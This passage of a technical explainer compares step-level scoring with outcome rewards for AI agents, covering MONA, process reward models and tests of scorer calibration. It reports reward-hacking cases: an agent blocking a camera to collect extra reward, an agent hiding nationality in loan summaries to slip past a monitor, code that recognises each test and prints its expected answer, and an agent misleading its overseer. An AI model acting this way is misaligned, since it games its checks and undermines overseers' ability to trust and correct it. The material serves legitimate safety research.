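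The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone. They suggest that the model tended to avoid the subject before training.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward for both. The MONA agent pushed in a single box. When the researchers added noise to the approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead became less reliable, but letting it plan somewhat further ahead restored its performance without leading it to block the camera. Developers can adjust how far ahead the agent optimises, but outside a toy grid they may not know at what point the cheating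 begins.

These environments demonstrate the mechanism well, but the two that use language models have only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about runs of fifty steps.

### What approval can't do

MONA limits an agent to plans whose value the overseer can foresee. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent would have great difficulty learning such a move, because nobody would have approved it. They expect MONA agents to earn less reward than ordinary ones almost by definition. In Go, where winning is perfectly defined, this loss brings no benefit. It may be worth accepting when the reward is flawed and a surprising plan is as likely to exploit the flaw as to be a real discovery. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought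 the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

Approval also stops working if it depends on what the action leads to. In the loan environment, the researchers tried scoring each rewritten application by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result. The agent being trained couldn't coordinate with its own later self, but it again learned to cheat over several steps, by writing summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to use nationality.

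The same objection applies to scoring steps by continuations, which credits a step for whatever follows from it, including a successful deception. An evaluator who only wants to measure the agent needs that information, but a developer using MONA has to keep it out of the reward. DM-PRM would also break MONA's rule, because its judge reads the rest of the run and the outcome.

To counter flattery, in which an agent tells users what they want to hear, some researchers recommend the opposite approach. They show overseers a simulation of what the advice leads to, so that pleasant but bad advice no longer earns a high rating. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to judge in advance and deal with flattery by other means, because MONA does not address cheating that takes only one step. Their programming agent could still have written code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. A MONA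 agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. They define a step as ending when the environment responds, so a mathematical solution written in one go is a single step. MONA would therefore not prevent any of the three exploits that Rahman and colleagues found.

Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. This advice doesn't cover how the overseer learns to judge. A shop manager who approves refund decisions probably learned which ones work by seeing how earlier ones turned out. If the manager keeps revising the standards for approval after seeing the agent's results, outcomes still influence approval, though more slowly than through a continuation. The experiments kept each source of approval fixed during training, so they don't show how much an overseer can safely learn from the agent's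 results.

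## Testing step scores against outcomes

A step score can look sensible and still be useless, so an evaluator should test it before relying on it to stop, compare or train agents. The test goes as follows:

1. Decide what the score should mean, such as this agent's chance of success or the correctness of the step.
2. Choose a reference that measures the same thing more reliably.
3. Collect new runs on tasks that played no part in building the scorer.
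4. Compare the scores with the reference in four ways: calibration, separation of good runs from bad, direction of change within a run, and ranking of alternatives in one state.

| Reference | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many continuations from each state | This agent's chance of success | Random error, plus any fault in the checker |
| A planner's exact solution | What the best possible agent could still achieve | Needs a problem with formal rules |
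| People who don't know the outcome | Whether a step is correct or follows a rule | Experts are expensive and disagree |
| Replay with one step changed | Whether a different step would have changed the result | Needs a restorable state and a placebo run |

A good scorer appears inaccurate when it is tested against the wrong reference. For example, sending the split refund was correct but lowered the agent's chance of success by 0.25. A scorer that judges correctness would rate that step highly, so it would fail a test against continuations.

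### Exact labels from a planner

In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) get step labels from a planning program that always finds an optimal solution. They use puzzles and transport problems written in a formal language that defines every state, action and goal. In each state, they draw several random actions and grade them using the planner. They then take an optimal action and repeat the process in the next state.

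| Action | Grade |
|---|---|
| Belongs to an optimal plan | 1 |
| Possible, but not optimal | 0.75 |
| Forces the agent to return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Impossible in this state | 0 |

The resulting dataset contains about 985,000 graded steps from 14,714 problems. Pisano and Navigli built it to train process reward models, and report that adding it to existing training data improved the models in mathematics and other fields. The dataset also suits the ranking test because each state comes with several graded alternatives.

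However, the grades don't measure value. A dead end gets a higher grade than an impossible action, even though a dead end rules out success and an impossible action may change nothing. To test value estimates, an evaluator should use the planner to check whether the goal is still reachable and how many steps it would take. Because the collection follows an optimal path through each problem, it doesn't test whether a scorer recognises a recovery from a mistake. Random bad actions are also probably easier to spot than a trained agent's mistakes.

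In a puzzle small enough to list every state, an evaluator can calculate the exact value of each state under the agent's own policy. If the number of steps is limited, the evaluator can start from the final states and work backwards using the agent's action probabilities.

### The four tests

To test calibration, the evaluator takes the states that scored about 0.7 and counts how many of their runs succeeded. If the scores are calibrated, about 70% did. This needs only finished runs, but all the states in a run share one outcome, so the evaluator should use one state per run. With 400 runs in the group, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points. Calibration matters most when someone uses the scores as probabilities, for example by multiplying them. If each of 20 steps has a 0.95 chance of being correct given the earlier ones, the whole solution has a 0.36 chance. If the scorer gives each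 step 0.97 instead, the product is 0.54.

Separation (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. The evaluator should take the scores well before the end of the run, because later scores may only reflect an outcome that is already visible.

In the direction test, the evaluator checks whether the score and the reference rise and fall together from one state to the next. To avoid counting noise as change, the evaluator can use half of the continuations to select the clear changes and the other half to measure their direction. A scorer also has to do better than always guessing the more common direction.

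The ranking test gives the scorer several possible next steps from one state. Counting how often it picks the best one treats a slightly worse choice the same as a much worse one, so the average value lost by its choices is a more informative measure. Before the order query in the refund run, the best step is worth 0.70 and answering from memory is worth 0.50, so choosing to answer from memory loses 0.20. If answering from memory had been worth 0.69, choosing it would have lost only 0.01.

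### The task-difficulty trap

A scorer can pass the first two tests without knowing anything about individual steps. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a chance of success of 0.9, and half are hard, with a chance of 0.1. During each run, the chance moves up or down by 0.05. Differences between tasks contribute a variance of 0.4² = 0.16, and movements within runs contribute 0.05² = 0.0025. A scorer that recognises the task and always answers 0.9 or 0.1 therefore explains

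0.16 / (0.16 + 0.0025) = 98%

of the variance, although it gives every step a change of zero.

The table compares this scorer with one that gives the exact values and one that reverses every movement, giving 0.85 when the true value is 0.95. It assumes that each run contributes one state, taken after the movement, and that there are equal numbers of rises and falls.

| Test | Knows only the task | Gets every movement backwards | Knows the exact values |
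|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| AUROC, all runs together | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.925 |
| AUROC, runs of the same task | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Direction of change | Never predicts a change | Always wrong | Always right |

Real critics can behave like this, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found when critics with high explained variance ranked next steps at close to chance.

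Comparing states only within the same task fixes this. If the evaluator subtracts each task's average from both the scores and the reference, the first scorer explains 0% of the remaining variance. The second gets −300%, because its errors are twice as large as the movements.

This stricter comparison needs a precise reference. With 36 continuations per state, the sampling variance is about 0.9 × 0.1 / 36 = 0.0025, the same as the real variance within tasks. Even exact values would then explain only half of the variation in the reference.

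### What outcomes cost

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two agents is better may not need step scores. If both succeed about half the time and each completes n runs, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25 / n). For a difference of 5 percentage points to equal two standard errors, n has to be

0.5 / 0.025² = 800

runs for each agent. As with continuations, detecting a true difference of this size four times out of five takes about twice as many, or 1,570 runs each. The number rises with the square of the precision, so a difference of 1 point takes 20,000 runs each at two standard errors.

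At the earlier price of 10 cents per run, 1,600 runs cost $160, less than a third of the $510 it would cost to score every step of a single 50-step run by continuation. Outcomes are harder to obtain when each run takes weeks, uses a scarce resource or puts someone at risk.

Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce the number of runs needed. In the population above, the outcomes have a total variance of about 0.25, and differences in task difficulty account for 0.16 of it. If both agents find the same tasks hard, that part cancels, leaving 0.09. The evaluator then needs 2 × 0.09 / 0.025², or about 290 runs per agent instead of 800.

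### Where outcomes mislead

More runs don't help if the outcome measures the wrong thing. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of a model reaching the right answer by luck. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly finds that he uses six a day. It then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies six by two and gets the correct answer, 12.

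A faulty checker creates a different problem. If it passes a share a of the bad runs and rejects a share b of the good ones, an agent with a true success rate of p has a measured rate of

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a checker passes a fraction a of failed runs and rejects a fraction b of successful ones. If these error rates are the same for both agents, the measured difference between the agents shrinks by a factor of 1 − a − b. With both rates at 10%, a 5-point difference is measured as 4 points, and the test needs 1,250 runs per agent instead of 800. An agent that has learned to fool the checker causes a more serious problem. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time, and the checker's only error is to pass a fifth of one agent's failures. That agent's measured success rate is 60%, and more runs make its false advantage look more certain.

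A checker can also be accurate but incomplete. One that compares only the refund amount would pass an agent that read another customer's records along the way. Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant trained to maximise user satisfaction, which might steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They argue that judging each action separately would not reward this steering, but their experiments didn't test that claim.

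Rare harm is easy to miss even with a complete checker. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, an 800-run test has a 45% chance of containing no example. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 3,000 runs.

Step scores avoid these problems only if they come from a different source. Testing them against continuations graded by the same faulty checker will only confirm the checker's errors.

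### Early comparisons in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. One version learned only from final answers, by training on its own solutions that ended correctly. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people. Each version then wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a trained scorer chose among them. The last column gives the share of correct answers whose solutions contained at least one step that people judged wrong.

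| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two versions reached similar final answers, but the one trained on final answers made more reasoning errors than the one trained on demonstrations. The size of that gap is uncertain. The error rates were 7.9% and 4.8%, respectively, if both raters had to find an error, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater was enough. This comparison doesn't test training on step scores.

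The last two rows do compare scorers, and their results hardly differ. The outcome-trained scorer was in effect a critic, because it predicted after every step whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this result may not hold in fields where bad steps often lead to good outcomes.

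The scores were also useful for deciding when not to answer. When the system with the step-trained scorer declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, its error rate fell from 14.1% to 2.7% on the questions it still answered. But using a scorer to choose each next step, rather than to choose among finished solutions, raised the error rate by one or two percentage points in early experiments.

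*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), from OpenAI, found a clear advantage for step labels on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, compared with 1,560 solutions in the earlier study. A model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and each scorer picked one solution per problem. The step-trained scorer's picks were correct 78.2% of the time, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. It beat the outcome-trained scorer and a majority vote for every number of candidate solutions, and its lead grew with that number.

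The two large scorers learned from different data. The outcome-trained one had about ten times as many solutions, sampled evenly, while the labellers mostly saw wrong solutions chosen because they looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which three scorers learned from identical solutions. The large step-trained scorer supplied the labels for two of them:

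- The first learned from a label for each step, up to the first error.
- The second learned from one label per solution, which was "correct" only if every step passed.
- The third learned from an automatic check of the final answer.

The first scorer did best with every amount of training data, and the second did better than the third. The gap between the first and second measures the benefit of knowing where the error is. The gap between the first and third also includes the harm from training on lucky successes, which the automatic check labels as correct. Lightman and colleagues consider the second scorer the fairer baseline, but the third is more realistic for a developer who has only an answer checker.

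"Let's Verify Step by Step" also tested the large scorers on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams published after the model's training data was collected. The step-trained scorer got 72.9% right, the outcome-trained scorer 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. The outcome-trained scorer did worse than the vote on all three science and calculus exams, and its overall lead over the vote came from the competition questions.

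The human labellers knew the correct final answer, which helped them notice their own misunderstandings but also showed them which solutions had failed. The scorer trained on their labels was slightly too generous, so Lightman and colleagues counted a step as wrong whenever the scorer gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

Lightman and colleagues think their results differ from the earlier study's because of the amount of labelling. In their smaller experiment, a little step supervision worked about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and step supervision did better as the amount of both increased. Their main test measures only how well the scorer separates good from bad finished solutions to the same problem. This keeps differences in task difficulty from distorting the comparison, but it doesn't test whether the scorer can track changes within a run or choose the next step.

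### Results outside mathematics

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in mathematics and then in 14 fields, including law, health and physics. They trained two step scorers and two outcome scorers from the same underlying model. One scorer of each kind gave a number directly, and the other wrote a critique first.

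In mathematics, the direct step scorer beat the direct outcome scorer, as Lightman and colleagues had found. Across the 14 fields, the two were about equal. Of all four scorers, the outcome scorer that wrote critiques did best and the step scorer that wrote critiques did worst. The pattern held for solutions by five different models.

Lee and colleagues attribute part of this to long solutions. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps and its errors are independent, it accepts 90% of flawless five-step solutions but only 36% of flawless 50-step ones. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the errors, the expected squared error of a step scorer's verdict, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. The evidence from the 14 fields is weaker. The correlation between a field's average solution length and the scorer's improvement over a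 majority vote was −0.61 for the step scorer that wrote critiques and −0.06 for the direct one. With only 14 fields, just the first is clearly different from zero.

Step scorers also did badly on solutions that contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. Lee and colleagues treat these as recoveries that the scorers missed. Some are, but others reached the right answer by luck, and a step scorer is right to reject those. Some of the outcome scorers' advantage may therefore come from using the final answer as the reference.

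People labelled the steps in mathematics, but a language model labelled them in the other fields. In a separate test, adding random errors to the human labels made the direct step scorer perform much worse. The step scorer that wrote critiques was also at a disadvantage because its training examples had to match the label at every step up to the first error, which removed many of the long solutions. The study is good evidence that step scoring isn't always better, but it doesn't show how step scorers would perform in law or medicine with careful human labels.

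Results from training are also mixed. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes experiments with a method called PAPO. In these experiments, step rewards alone led to reward hacking and collapse, and multiplying step rewards by outcome rewards brought only small and inconsistent gains over outcome rewards alone.

### When outcomes are enough in theory

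In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask whether learning from outcomes requires much more data in principle. They compare a set of logged runs that records the reward at every step with one that records only the total.

The answer depends on how well the logs cover the new policy's behaviour. Suppose the logged agent chose at random between two actions at each of ten steps, and the new policy always takes the first. On average, only one logged run in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout, so the new policy is 1,024 times as likely as the logged agent to produce that run. This ratio measures coverage of whole runs. If the state doesn't depend on earlier choices, the ratio for a single step is only 2, because half of the logged runs take the first action at any given step.

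Researchers had expected outcome supervision to depend on the first ratio, which grows exponentially with length. Jia and colleagues prove that the second is enough. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards in each run add up to the recorded total. Apart from a constant, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is then at most

H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, C is the largest single-step ratio, n is the number of runs, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

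A fitted reward can give the right total for a run even when its step rewards are wrong, because errors can cancel. For example, it may be 0.3 too high before some state and 0.3 too low after it. But if many runs reach that state by different routes and leave it in different ways, errors that vary between routes will make some of the totals wrong. So if the totals are accurate, the error before each common state must be nearly the same on every route, and so must the error after it. A new policy that visits the same states will then also get nearly the right total. Since the reward for an individual step can still be wrong, the theorem supports using outcomes to learn a policy, but not using the fitted rewards to score each decision.

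"No harder" is also a technical term here, meaning that the amount of data may differ by a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. The bound on n grows with H³, which is 125,000 for a 50-step run. The proof leaves open whether outcome supervision needs that much more data.

For a language model, the state usually includes all the text so far, so the last state contains the whole run. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the single-step ratio as large as the whole-run ratio. Step supervision relies on the same coverage, so the comparison still holds, but neither guarantee is of much practical use in this case.

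The theorem also assumes that the logs already exist, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the recorded total is the sum of the true step rewards. It doesn't cover cases where the checker is faulty or a harm is missing from the outcome. In those cases, human step labels would add information that the total lacks.

### Advantages as step rewards

Jia and colleagues also prove that training on the advantages of any fixed policy leads to the same best policy as training on outcomes, provided the advantages are exact. This doesn't hold for action values. In one of the paper's examples, training on action values produces a policy whose total reward is at least 1/3 below the best, where total reward lies between 0 and 1.

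For example, a support agent can pass a refund to a colleague, which succeeds 80% of the time whatever the agent does next. It can also handle the refund itself, which always succeeds if it then checks the account number and otherwise always fails. The current agent tosses a coin to decide whether to pass on the refund and, if it keeps it, another to decide whether to check the number, so its starting value is 0.65.

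| Plan | True chance of success | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass it on, then confirm | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 |
| Handle it, then check | 1.0 | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 |

Summing action values ranks the worse plan higher because it counts the colleague's good prospects twice. Each advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent was already in, so the plans' summed advantages differ by 0.20, exactly the true difference. The same cancellation ensures that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

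The result holds for any policy, but the choice of policy matters in practice. A fixed policy that hardly ever succeeds gives the agent almost no help, as with the provers Setlur and colleagues studied.

### Choosing between step scores and outcomes

Uesato and colleagues recommend feedback on outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and feedback on the process otherwise. Later evidence indicates that the choice also depends on the quality of the step labels and the length of the runs.

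| Situation | What to use |
|---|---|
| Comparing two agents when runs are cheap and the checker is reliable | Outcomes, with the same tasks for both agents |
| Choosing among short mathematical solutions, with accurate step labels for training | Step scores |
| Choosing among long solutions, with noisy step labels or frequent recoveries | A scorer trained on outcomes |
| Reasoning that people will read or learn from | Both |
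| A checker that misses some kinds of harm | Both, with step checks aimed at those harms |
| Stopping an agent before an irreversible action | Step scores that pass the direction and ranking tests |
| Finding what to fix after a failure | Both: step scores to propose a repair, and outcomes of replays to test it |
| Outcomes that take years to arrive | Both: early indicators now, and a few long studies to check them |
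| Outcomes that nobody will ever see | Step scores from people who agree when they judge independently |
| Training an agent with a reliable checker | Outcomes, with estimated advantages added if learning is too slow |
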